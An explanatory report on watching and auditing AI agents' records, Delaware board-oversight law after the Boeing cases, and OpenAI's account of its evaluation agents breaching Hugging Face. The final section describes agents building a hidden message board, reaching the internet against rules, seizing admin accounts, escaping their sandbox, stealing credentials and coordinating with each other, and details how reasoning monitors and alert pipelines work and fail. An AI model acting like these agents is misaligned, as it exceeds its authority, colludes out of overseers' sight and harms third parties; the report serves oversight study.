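# Watching an AI agent's reasoning live and auditing it afterwards: what each can tell a board

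## What an agent's record contains and what a board asks of it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and move money. A run is one agent's work on one task, from the instruction to the end. It leaves records of each thing the agent did, the text the model produced along the way, and messages to and from staff. The people responsible for the agent can read these records during the run or afterwards, but in both cases they depend on what somebody chose to keep.

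Suppose a furniture retailer has a payments agent. A customer asks for a £640 refund on a desk 33 days after delivery. The retailer's policy allows refunds within 30 days, but a manager may grant exceptions. The agent looks up the order, retrieves the policy and writes a few paragraphs of reasoning. In one, it notes that the courier took five days to collect the returned desk and that a manager could approve an exception. In the next, it concludes that the policy is clear. It then sends a refusal and closes the ticket without consulting anyone. Six weeks later the customer complains, and a director asks what happened.

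### The layers of record

The retailer would look first at the action log, which records the agent's tool calls with their inputs, results and times. The sample log in *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of how companies run agents, also concerns a refund. At 10:21:03.112 a planning agent splits the request into a policy check, a call to the refund system and a verification, and an entry from a policy agent follows about a third of a second later. Commercial logging platforms keep this kind of record well. But the agent's own software usually writes the log, and as *AgentSpy* (2026) points out, such a log leaves out what the programs started by the agent did afterwards. This omission matters little for a refund, but it matters a great deal for an agent that writes and runs code.

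Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer or action. In the refund run, it is the only place where the manager appears. Companies that store this reasoning tend to keep it as unstructured text, which *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares to keeping customers' addresses in free-text notes instead of in columns for city and postcode. Somebody can read the reasoning of one run, but it is harder to count how many refusals passed over a manager. According to *AgentSpy*, some providers return the reasoning encrypted, so the customer can see the agent's actions but can't read its reasoning.

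Users often see a reasoning summary, a shortened version of the written reasoning that a model produces and the provider shows in place of the original. For the refund, the summary might say that the agent checked the order and policy, found the request outside the return window, and declined it. All of that is true, but it leaves out the manager.

The model produces its text through internal activity, the numbers it computes for each word. A retailer that rents its model from a provider has no access to these numbers. Researchers with access can read some of them, with difficulty.

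If the agent had escalated, meaning it had passed a decision or a warning to a person, the manager's answer would probably be in a ticket or a chat message, outside the agent's log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that approvals, retries and handoffs between agents are often missing from the records of current systems. In its example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval for the second version. If the log contains only a database query and the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or got round it.

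A transcript is the full record of a run: instructions, written reasoning where available, actions and results. It may omit approvals, and it does not include the agent's internal activity.

### Watching a run and auditing it

Live observability is the ability to see an agent's actions, reasoning and requests for help soon enough to intervene in the run. The company's operations staff, or a second model acting as a monitor, watch the run for whoever has the authority to stop the agent. In the refund run, that person would have had perhaps a few seconds between the sentence about the manager and the refusal. An article from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, argues that most companies have "instrumentation without intervention", meaning they can log what an agent did but cannot stop what it is about to do. The article gives no figures, but the claim fits the fact that many firms bought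 their logging tools for debugging.

A retrospective audit examines records after a run has ended to establish what happened and why. Internal auditors, the model's provider or outside investigators carry it out, hours to years later, for management, the board, a regulator or a court. It can draw on several systems, including the manager's inbox, but Nian and colleagues stress that it cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured.

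A transparency report is a company's own published account of a system or an incident. Its readers are customers, investors, regulators and the press, and the company decides when to publish it and what to include. The retailer's report might give the number of refunds its agent refused last year, including the one for the desk.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic detectors did not identify failed runs much better when they had the whole run, as an auditor does, than when they had only part of it, as a live monitor does. It tested them on 660 recorded runs of agents that used tools to serve users. The detectors were given the first quarter of each run, then half, three quarters and all of it, and had to identify which runs would fail or had failed. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a failed run above a successful one, so 0.5 is guessing. No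 detector reached 0.70 at any point, and the best score on finished runs was 0.665. These detectors used the length of a run, counts of events and the links between steps, so a monitor that reads the text might do better.

The same benchmark has a harder test for the later audit. Eleven language models read the transcripts of 126 failed runs and tried to identify the step that decided the failure, which human reviewers had already marked. The best model, GPT-5.5, picked the right step in 45% of runs, compared with 12% for random choice. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45% and 50% in a separate check. The eleven models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may explain part of the shortfall. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a thin record and a weak method produce the same low score, so a company can't tell from a failed audit alone which of the two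 to fix.

### Why an agent's reasons are harder to infer than a server's faults

The engineer Rudolf E. Kálmán coined the control theory term "observability" in 1960, according to O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, for how well one can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. For example, one can work out a train's speed from readings of its position over time, but no number of speed readings alone will give its position. In a linear system, the state x, made up of n quantities, changes by x(t+1) = Ax(t), and the sensors give y(t) = Cx(t). An observer can recover the whole state if and only if the matrix made by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

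Software engineers borrowed the word and use it more loosely. They call a system observable if its metrics, logs and traces (a trace follows one request through all the parts of a system) let an engineer work out what is going wrong. Packt's *Mastering Distributed Tracing* recounts a 2018 argument by Bryan Cantrill, one of the creators of the diagnostic tool DTrace, that the strict definition is impractical for software because nobody can know the complete internal state of such complex systems.

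When an ordinary program refuses a refund, an engineer can find the reason by following the inputs through the code to the line that produced the refusal. *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason*, a practitioner's essay, describes an agent whose log holds every lookup, the exact policy text and the final message, yet nobody can tell the customer why those inputs led to a refusal. The choice happened inside the model's computation, which has no line of refund logic to read. Running the agent again is a poor substitute because, as *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes, the same request leads to a different set of actions on each run.

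*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies Kálmán's question to language models. Any single word is compatible with infinitely many internal states. But if the model is deterministic and the observer has the complete text, including everything that went into the model, the text determines the internal state. This does not hold if some instructions are hidden from the observer, because several internal histories could then produce the same output. Even when the internal state can be recovered, it is of limited use to a board, because it is a very long list of numbers that only someone with the model could compute, and it does not explain why a customer did not get £640 back.

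An agent's reason for an action can change what kind of incident a company has. *AgentSpy* describes one of the cases that OpenAI began to disclose in September 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public paste site without authorization. The agent already had the correct data and uploaded it only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the action log alone, the upload looks like a leak or theft. It was a breach either way, but a company that suspects theft will look for an attacker, and here it needed to fix a citation tool.

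Written reasoning is the obvious place to look for such motives, but in experiments, models have been found to leave the real cause of an answer out of it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the text reflects what caused the answer or action. Monitorability, a related property, is the degree to which an observer can predict or detect a given behaviour from the available record. Reasoning that leaves out some causes can still give a monitor enough information to catch a particular kind of misconduct.

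### Five questions

A board that has to account for the refund needs to know what the agent did, why, what alternatives it considered, whom it asked, and whether an outsider can verify the answers. Different layers of the agent's record are relevant to each of these questions.

| Question | Layer that could answer it | What it would give for the invented refund |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Action log | It read the order and the policy, sent a refusal and closed the ticket |
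| Why? | Written reasoning, with internal activity as a possible check | The text cites the 30-day limit; whether the limit caused the refusal stays uncertain |
| What alternatives did it consider? | Written reasoning, if someone kept it in full | An exception from a manager, because of the courier |
| Whom did it ask? | Action log together with approval records | Nobody, provided the records cover every channel for asking |
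| Can an outsider verify this? | No single layer | Only if the retailer can show that its records are complete and that nobody changed them after the complaint |

The last row involves tamper-evident records, which can still be changed but are designed so that any later change can be detected. The outsider may be conducting a forensic review, which is an examination by people independent of the record's owner, to a standard fit for a dispute or a court.

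Nian and colleagues give their own list of questions for auditors: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They leave out the model's reasons and consider only actions and rules that a machine can check against the record. They point out that compliance is undecidable when the record lacks a fact the rule depends on, which applies directly to the desk. Suppose the retailer requires the agent to consult a manager whenever a courier caused the delay. If the log has no field for the cause of a delay, no one can establish whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events are logged.

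An action log can also mislead a board on the fourth question. A log with no message to a manager is equally consistent with an agent that never asked and one that asked through a channel nobody logged. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of a run. The scheme remains a proposal, because their evidence comes from tools they built themselves and they have not yet done a complete audit of a deployed system.

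A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is unusually specific about what a company should keep. The Consensus came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Under the companion report's principle of auditability, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. The report calls for developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, as well as reasoning traces, described as "goal decomposition, rejected plans, and the influence of retrieved information on decisions". A retailer that followed the principle would therefore have a record that its agent rejected the plan of asking the manager.

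The principle is guidance and has no legal force. It is also limited in practice, because a developer can log only the rejected plans that the agent writes out. As a partial remedy, the essay on audit logs proposes making the agent record, before it acts, its decision, the main factors, the rule it is applying and the options it ruled out. Unlike an explanation the model produces six weeks later, a reason recorded before the refusal could have influenced it. The record is still the model's own account, and the essay recommends labelling it as one.

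Directors are expected under company law to have some system of reporting in place, but they will seldom read any of these records. They get a paper based on an incident summary, which someone else wrote from a dashboard or a handful of transcripts. TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail, which establishes that a step took place and who approved it, from a decision trail, which also preserves what the human reviewer saw. Its examples are recruiters and line managers who sign off on the strength of a score or a summary, and directors are further from the raw record than either. The retailer's quarterly paper might give accurate figures for refunds refused, complaints received and the average time to close a ticket, but not show how often the agent thinks of asking a manager and then does not. A director who wants that count would have to request it, and someone would need to have kept the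 agent's written reasoning to produce it.

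## The Boeing case: what a board is expected to know

How much directors must know about their company's operations depends on where the company is registered. More than half of the largest listed American companies are registered in Delaware, so its courts' rulings matter well beyond the state. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury, has ruled twice on what Boeing's board knew about safety. In 2021, after two crashes, it let shareholders pursue a claim against the directors. In 2026, it dismissed a shareholder claim brought after a panel blew out of an aircraft in flight. Between the crashes and the blowout, Boeing had rebuilt the way safety information reached its board.

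### Caremark and Marchand

The duty is named after Caremark, a health-care company whose shareholders sued its directors over illegal payments to doctors. In 1996 the court approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to give the company a working system of information and reporting. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court set out two ways to breach the duty. Directors can fail to set up any reporting system, or they can have one and consciously ignore the warnings that come through it, which lawyers call red flags.

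Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Morgan Zurn, the judge in both Boeing cases, explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) that even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness, is not enough. The 1996 opinion called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and most fail before trial.

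*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, had a lethal outbreak of listeria in its plants. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) recounts how the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated a claim against Blue Bell's board that a lower court had thrown out. The company's managers reported to the directors on operations, but the managers decided whether those reports covered food safety. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the court held that Caremark "would be a chimera" if reporting at management's discretion were enough for a risk that is "essential and mission critical". Food safety is plainly such a risk for a company that sells only food, so its directors have to make their own effort to hear about it.

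### The 737 MAX ruling of 2021

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing's shareholders used their legal right to inspect company records to obtain board papers, then sued the directors on the company's behalf.

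Zurn's opinion of September 2021 describes a board with almost no arrangements for hearing about safety. No committee's charter covered aircraft safety, and the audit committee, which handled risk, concentrated on financial risk. The board set aside no regular time for safety, and no rule required managers to report on it. Managers decided what to tell the directors, and mostly told them about production and the business. Employees' safety complaints could reach a review group of managers, but that group had no reporting line to the board. Boeing also had to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, but the judge did not accept managers' dealings with a regulator as a substitute for oversight by directors.

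The board's response to the first crash also counted against it. The board first held a call about the crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. The directors relied on the chief executive's account and treated the crash largely as a problem of publicity and legal exposure. Zurn held that the shareholders had a case both that the board had no reporting system for safety and that it had ignored the Lion Air crash as a red flag. Her evidence of bad faith included the lead director's later statements to the press about how quickly the board had met and what it had considered. The board's own papers contradicted him, which suggested that he knew what a board should have done.

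All of this came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the shareholders' factual claims are true unless the documents contradict them. No court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, to be paid to Boeing, and the court approved the settlement early in 2022. *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a note for corporate lawyers, ranks it among the largest settlements of its kind.

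The settlement also changed who had to report to the board and what they had to report. Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors and a safety organisation that reports to both the committee and the chief engineer. It agreed to have at least three directors with aviation, engineering or product safety experience, and it separated the posts of chief executive and chair.

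### The door plug ruling of 2026

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The fuselage had reached Boeing's factory with defective rivets. Workers took out the four bolts that held the plug so they could replace the rivets, and never put the bolts back. They also didn't inspect the closed plug or record that they had opened it.

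Shareholders sued again, and this time the board papers helped the directors. Safety had been on the agenda of every board meeting. The new committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and managers had to report significant incidents to it or the board within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. In 95 pages of their complaint, the shareholders went through routine reports from this system and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn quoted the defendants' reply that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and worried that the shareholders' approach would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

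More specifically, she objected that many of the reports concerned business risk, such as an inexperienced workforce or late parts, where Delaware judges leave directors wide discretion. Others, she said, concerned problems that nobody had linked to the door plug, such as debris left in aircraft or poor control of tools. She added that some of the alleged warnings had never reached the directors in a form they could recognise.

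This last objection matters most to anyone who prepares reports for a board. The shareholders claimed that directors knew workers were failing to record the removal of parts, which is close to what went wrong with the door plug. But the 2022 and 2023 compliance reports mentioned only letters of investigation and other formal notices from the FAA. Because the reports were this vague, the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the notices were about, and the notices did not count against the directors.

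The board had plenty of detail about another problem. Boeing's workers must stamp each manufacturing step as complete, and some stamped steps incorrectly. Directors learned from the 2023 report that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that management's efforts had yet to produce meaningful improvement. Zurn still saw no need for the board to step in, because managers were working on the problem. After the blowout, an FAA audit identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance at Boeing and its supplier. A reporting system can therefore satisfy the court while violations continue at the factory.

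*Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) nonetheless advises directors to check that their reporting gives them meaningful oversight. That is sensible, because other boards have failed to get oversight claims dismissed. In January 2026 the same court allowed a claim against directors and officers of eXp World Holdings over their response to reports of sexual misconduct, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*. Yehonatan Shiman notes on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog that an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company's director to do so.

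### Applying the duty to AI agents

If Delaware's courts applied the reasoning of the Boeing and Blue Bell ice cream cases to AI agents, they would first have to decide whether the agents are central to the company's business. A furniture retailer's refund agent probably isn't. A payments company whose agents move customers' money, or a developer that sells agents, would find it harder to argue that its agents aren't central.

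A board in that position needs regular reports on what its agents do, which managers must not be free to omit. It also needs minutes and papers showing that directors read the reports and acted on them. Shareholders considering a suit begin with those documents. Since Delaware amended its company statute in 2025, their right to inspect has mostly covered formal records such as minutes and board materials, so they would seldom get an agent's transcripts this way. If the board's papers do not mention agents, a judge may infer that the directors never discussed them.

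These cases don't require directors to watch operations as they happen. Zurn repeats an earlier court's line that Caremark "does not demand omniscience", and even Boeing's strictest reporting rule allowed 24 hours. But such a rule only works if somebody notices the incident. When an agent can finish a harmful task in minutes and leave no visible damage, a person or a monitor may have to watch the run to catch it.

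The duty also does little to make a board find out why an agent acted as it did. A board can meet it with reports of what went wrong and what management is doing about it. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, expect Delaware courts to apply the existing principles to AI. They write that AI systems often work as black boxes, which in practice makes it harder for companies to monitor them and to review an incident afterwards. A director could ask in good faith why an agent refused a refund, get an honest "we don't know" and have done nothing wrong under Caremark.

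Directors' liability would depend heavily on whether the risk was a business risk or a legal one. Zurn cites a 2022 ruling over the hack of the software company SolarWinds, in which the judge observed that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. An agent that annoys customers by refusing reasonable exceptions is a business risk. If it refuses refunds that consumer law guarantees, or breaks into another company's computers, the company may be breaking the law, and a report of that to the board would look much more like a red flag. New statutes can also turn business risks into legal ones. Once a law such as the EU AI Act requires a company to keep certain logs, failing to keep them is a legal compliance problem as well as poor engineering.

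Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* goes further than the cases do, arguing that a patchwork of operational oversight does not satisfy the duty and that boards must look at AI risk across the whole enterprise. Marchand supports part of this, since Blue Bell had plenty of food-safety activity below board level. It is much less clear whether a court would demand a view of every AI system, including the trivial ones.

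No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI by May 2026, according to Bongiorno and colleagues. Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, by lawyers at Akerman, also reports no final decision. Shareholders have started to make the argument in other courts. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) describes a suit in California federal court alleging that the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The allegations concern how Alphabet made its models. A suit over something an agent did on its own would raise harder questions about what the board could have known.

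### Board committees at AI companies

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases, and it receives reports on monitoring after release. Together with the full board, it can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns.

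When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments about the committee. It now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and can require the business to take safety measures, including halting a release. Caremark does not require a board to have such a direct veto over products, because the duty concerns directors' efforts to stay informed and respond.

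The mandate is clearest about releases, but agents can also do harm during a company's own tests, before there is any release to delay. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during such tests. The committee oversaw OpenAI's review of the breach, but a review begins after the harm. For such events, a board needs something like Boeing's incident rule, which sets a deadline for telling directors about an incident, whether or not a product is about to ship.

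A wider commitment followed on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor at each company. The auditor is the notable addition because Boeing's directors and OpenAI's committee both depend heavily on information from management. An auditor with access to the underlying records could check whether a summary leaves something out.

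The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Boeing's safety committee came out of a court-approved settlement. A company that dropped its auditor next year would break no law, but its committee's minutes would still exist, and if the company were registered in Delaware, shareholders with a proper reason could ask to see them.

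## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach: what live signals showed and who received them

OpenAI's staff noticed problems with the company's agents three times before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, staff saw only part of the problem, and the agents' runs either continued or soon resumed. Almost everything public about these early warnings comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of 26 August 2026. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The public therefore relies on OpenAI and the advisers it hired for accounts of what staff saw and decided before that week.

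### From late May to 20 July

The breach happened while OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. For these tests, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it puts on customers' models so that it could see the models' full skill. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI hosted on its own network. On 12 May, an agent in an earlier training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately could now exchange messages.

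Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw instances of internet access that the rules forbade. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or describe any decision it took.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones succeed. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and concluded that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but agents in ExploitGym are assigned to hack, so a port sweep could have looked like part of the task. The responders seem to have missed that agents had also created administrator accounts on Artifactory the previous evening.

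Late on 4 July, the agents generated so much activity that Artifactory went down, and on 5 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert. This time responders found an account the agents had created and scripts that let them run commands, and recognised that the agents had administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the report, OpenAI writes that the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for this response. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but that information had not reached the people deciding what to do next.

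OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It doesn't say who approved the restart, though it has since promised clearer rules on who can approve one. Anyone relying only on the 5 July investigation would have seen a compromised server that engineers had repaired. The observations from May and June showed that agents kept finding ways to talk to each other and get online, so anyone who had also seen those observations could have expected the agents to try again. The agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

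Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production workers (the processes that serve its datasets), collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's account includes no alert from its own systems between 5 and 19 July. Hugging Face's security team and the company's own agents detected the intrusion, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

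At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual calls to OpenAI's identity and permissions systems. Responders connected the calls to ExploitGym but had no reason yet to think Hugging Face was involved. They began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and credentials, from OpenAI's cloud store and took control of a machine underneath their test environment. The alert came while the agents were still working, but responders acted too late to prevent much.

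The Decoder, citing Reuters, dates the first clues in OpenAI's internal logs to the weekend of 18 and 19 July. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same outside storage account. The firm link came from comparing the two companies' records. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

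OpenAI's shorter published accounts leave out more. The blog post includes the late-May observation but not the 27 June alert. The table of key technical events at the end of the report omits both but lists the 19 July alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew the June alert from the report's full text. A director who received only the table would have concluded that no human noticed anything until 5 July.

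The two documents also differ in one important word. OpenAI writes in the report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have". Metz and Stone's Bloomberg article, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quotes the report's wording.

### How a monitor of written reasoning works

The tools behind the alerts of June and July monitored networks, accounts and servers. They could show that an agent was scanning ports, but staff had to guess why. Monitoring the agent's written reasoning also shows its stated purpose. While the agent works, a second model reads its reasoning and tool calls and scores the run against a description of misconduct, such as unauthorised access or data theft. If the score passes a threshold, the system alerts a person, who reads the transcript and decides whether to stop the run. A lower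 threshold catches more misconduct but produces more false alarms.

Such a monitor would have had plenty of plain text to read in July. One agent wrote of Hugging Face (HF), "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". Others looked at the message board, called its contents unethical and declined to join in. Their reasoning would have exposed the message board just as well as the participants' reasoning. OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it lacked authority, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Directors who want to know whom that agent asked would find that it was another agent.

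Nobody was reading any of this at the time. Before July, OpenAI ran its reasoning monitors on many of its main training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had considered the monitored work the highest-risk kind, because it combined advanced models with tools and sensitive systems. A hacking test with the safeguards off also seems to belong in that category. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that keeping a close eye on agents' logs and traces is "101 of agent monitoring".

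OpenAI has since built a system with several stages, which it set out on 29 October in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives the main steps:

- Small, cheap classifiers check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. OpenAI accepts false alarms at this stage so as to miss less, and sends on a random 5% of the activity that passes.
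- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents skip the classifiers and start here. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space.
- If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent reads the available transcripts, looks up what the evaluation was supposed to test and reconstructs what happened. Further automated investigation can follow.
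- A person decides what to do.

Looking up the purpose of the evaluation is a sensible addition, because the main difficulty on 27 June was distinguishing an agent that was attacking its assigned target from one that was trying to leave the test.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Since 7 August, when it decided that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for any other purpose. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. It didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

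OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The pause depends on people following this rule, but OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

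The pausing rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, assuming the system would have ranked a port sweep as severe. The on-call staff were free to let a real problem continue because they judged it tolerable. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that there was no problem, which they could not have done because they had just found one.

Both 30-minute clocks start after the agent acts. OpenAI is moving towards having the reviewer check its main training runs and internal coding agents at least every half hour. At that interval, 90 minutes could pass between an act and a pause even if everyone met their targets. On 11 July, the agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face and, 29 minutes later, posted live credentials for its systems on their message board. To stop an attack that quick, a monitor working at this pace would have to catch the preparations.

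### Would the present monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claimed in August that its current monitor, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It later replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment for the test, and more than 30 hours before the breach.

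These figures roughly fit the published timeline. Hugging Face's servers first returned internal data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Thirty hours before that is late on 9 July, the night when, according to OpenAI, two agents broke out of the sandbox. But agents had been reaching the internet since just after midnight on 8 July, nearly two days earlier. Unless "more than 30 hours" is a large understatement, either the monitor flagged neither that access nor the new message board, or OpenAI didn't include them in the replay.

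A bigger weakness is that OpenAI says it used its investigation of the incident to improve the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the types of behaviour that had occurred. A monitor should do well on a case that its makers studied while improving it, so the replay is weak evidence of how well it would catch kinds of misconduct nobody has seen yet. OpenAI also uses simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which people or models try to get past the monitor, and those are fairer tests.

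One of the outside investigators told Fortune (2026) that AI-generated analysis of the incident was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and Fortune took this as a reason to doubt monitoring in general. But explaining how a large group of agents carried out an attack over several days is much harder than noticing that one of them has written about using a leaked token.

The number of agents also helps OpenAI's case, because the monitor didn't need to catch all of them. Suppose 20 runs used the message board and the monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each one. If those chances were independent, the chance of flagging at least one run would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Agents running the same model on similar tasks would tend to escape detection in similar ways, so the true figure would be lower. An alert before the breach still seems likely, provided the agents' reasoning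 was as explicit as in the published samples.

It is much less certain that the alert would have prevented the breach. It would have paged staff at a company that had let the run continue after one correct diagnosis and, after a second, had repaired the server and restarted the tests two days later. The replay can't test what those staff would have done.

### The problem of false alarms

Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting misconduct in one transcript is a different task from raising useful alerts across millions of them. He accepts that the July agents did not mainly hide their intentions. But he worries that misconduct is so rare among an AI company's runs that false alarms would far outnumber real ones, and he writes that nobody has yet solved this problem.

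He was writing in August, before OpenAI's technical report, and treated the breach as one the reasoning monitor had missed. OpenAI has since said that no reasoning monitor was running on those tests. The breach is therefore evidence of a gap in coverage, and we can learn little from it about how good the monitors are. His point about false alarms doesn't depend on the July case.

An illustrative calculation shows its force. None of the numbers are OpenAI's. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 runs, of which 10 involve serious misconduct. Its monitor detects 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. It will raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so staff receive 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are real. In general, if p is the share of runs that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

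pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, f matters far more than d. Raising detection from 90% to 100% adds one true alert to the thousand false ones. If each alert takes half an hour to clear, clearing them all takes about 500 hours, or 63 eight-hour shifts. Reviewers who find nothing in a hundred consecutive alerts will start clearing them faster.

Checking alerts in several stages, as OpenAI does, is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms. Suppose a second reader examines the 1,009 alerts, keeps 90% of the true ones and discards 99% of the false ones. About 8 true alerts and 10 false ones remain, which a small team can handle, but the company now misses two bad runs in ten instead of one. The calculation assumes that the second reader's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both models wrongly flag the same odd but innocent transcripts, far more than 10 false alarms will get through.

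A company can also monitor more closely where trouble is more likely. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. If bad runs in the illustration were concentrated like the discussed tasks, with 93% of them in 22% of all runs, monitoring only that 22% would produce about 8 true alerts and 220 false ones. Nearly 4% of alerts would then be real, about four times the earlier share, with the same monitor.

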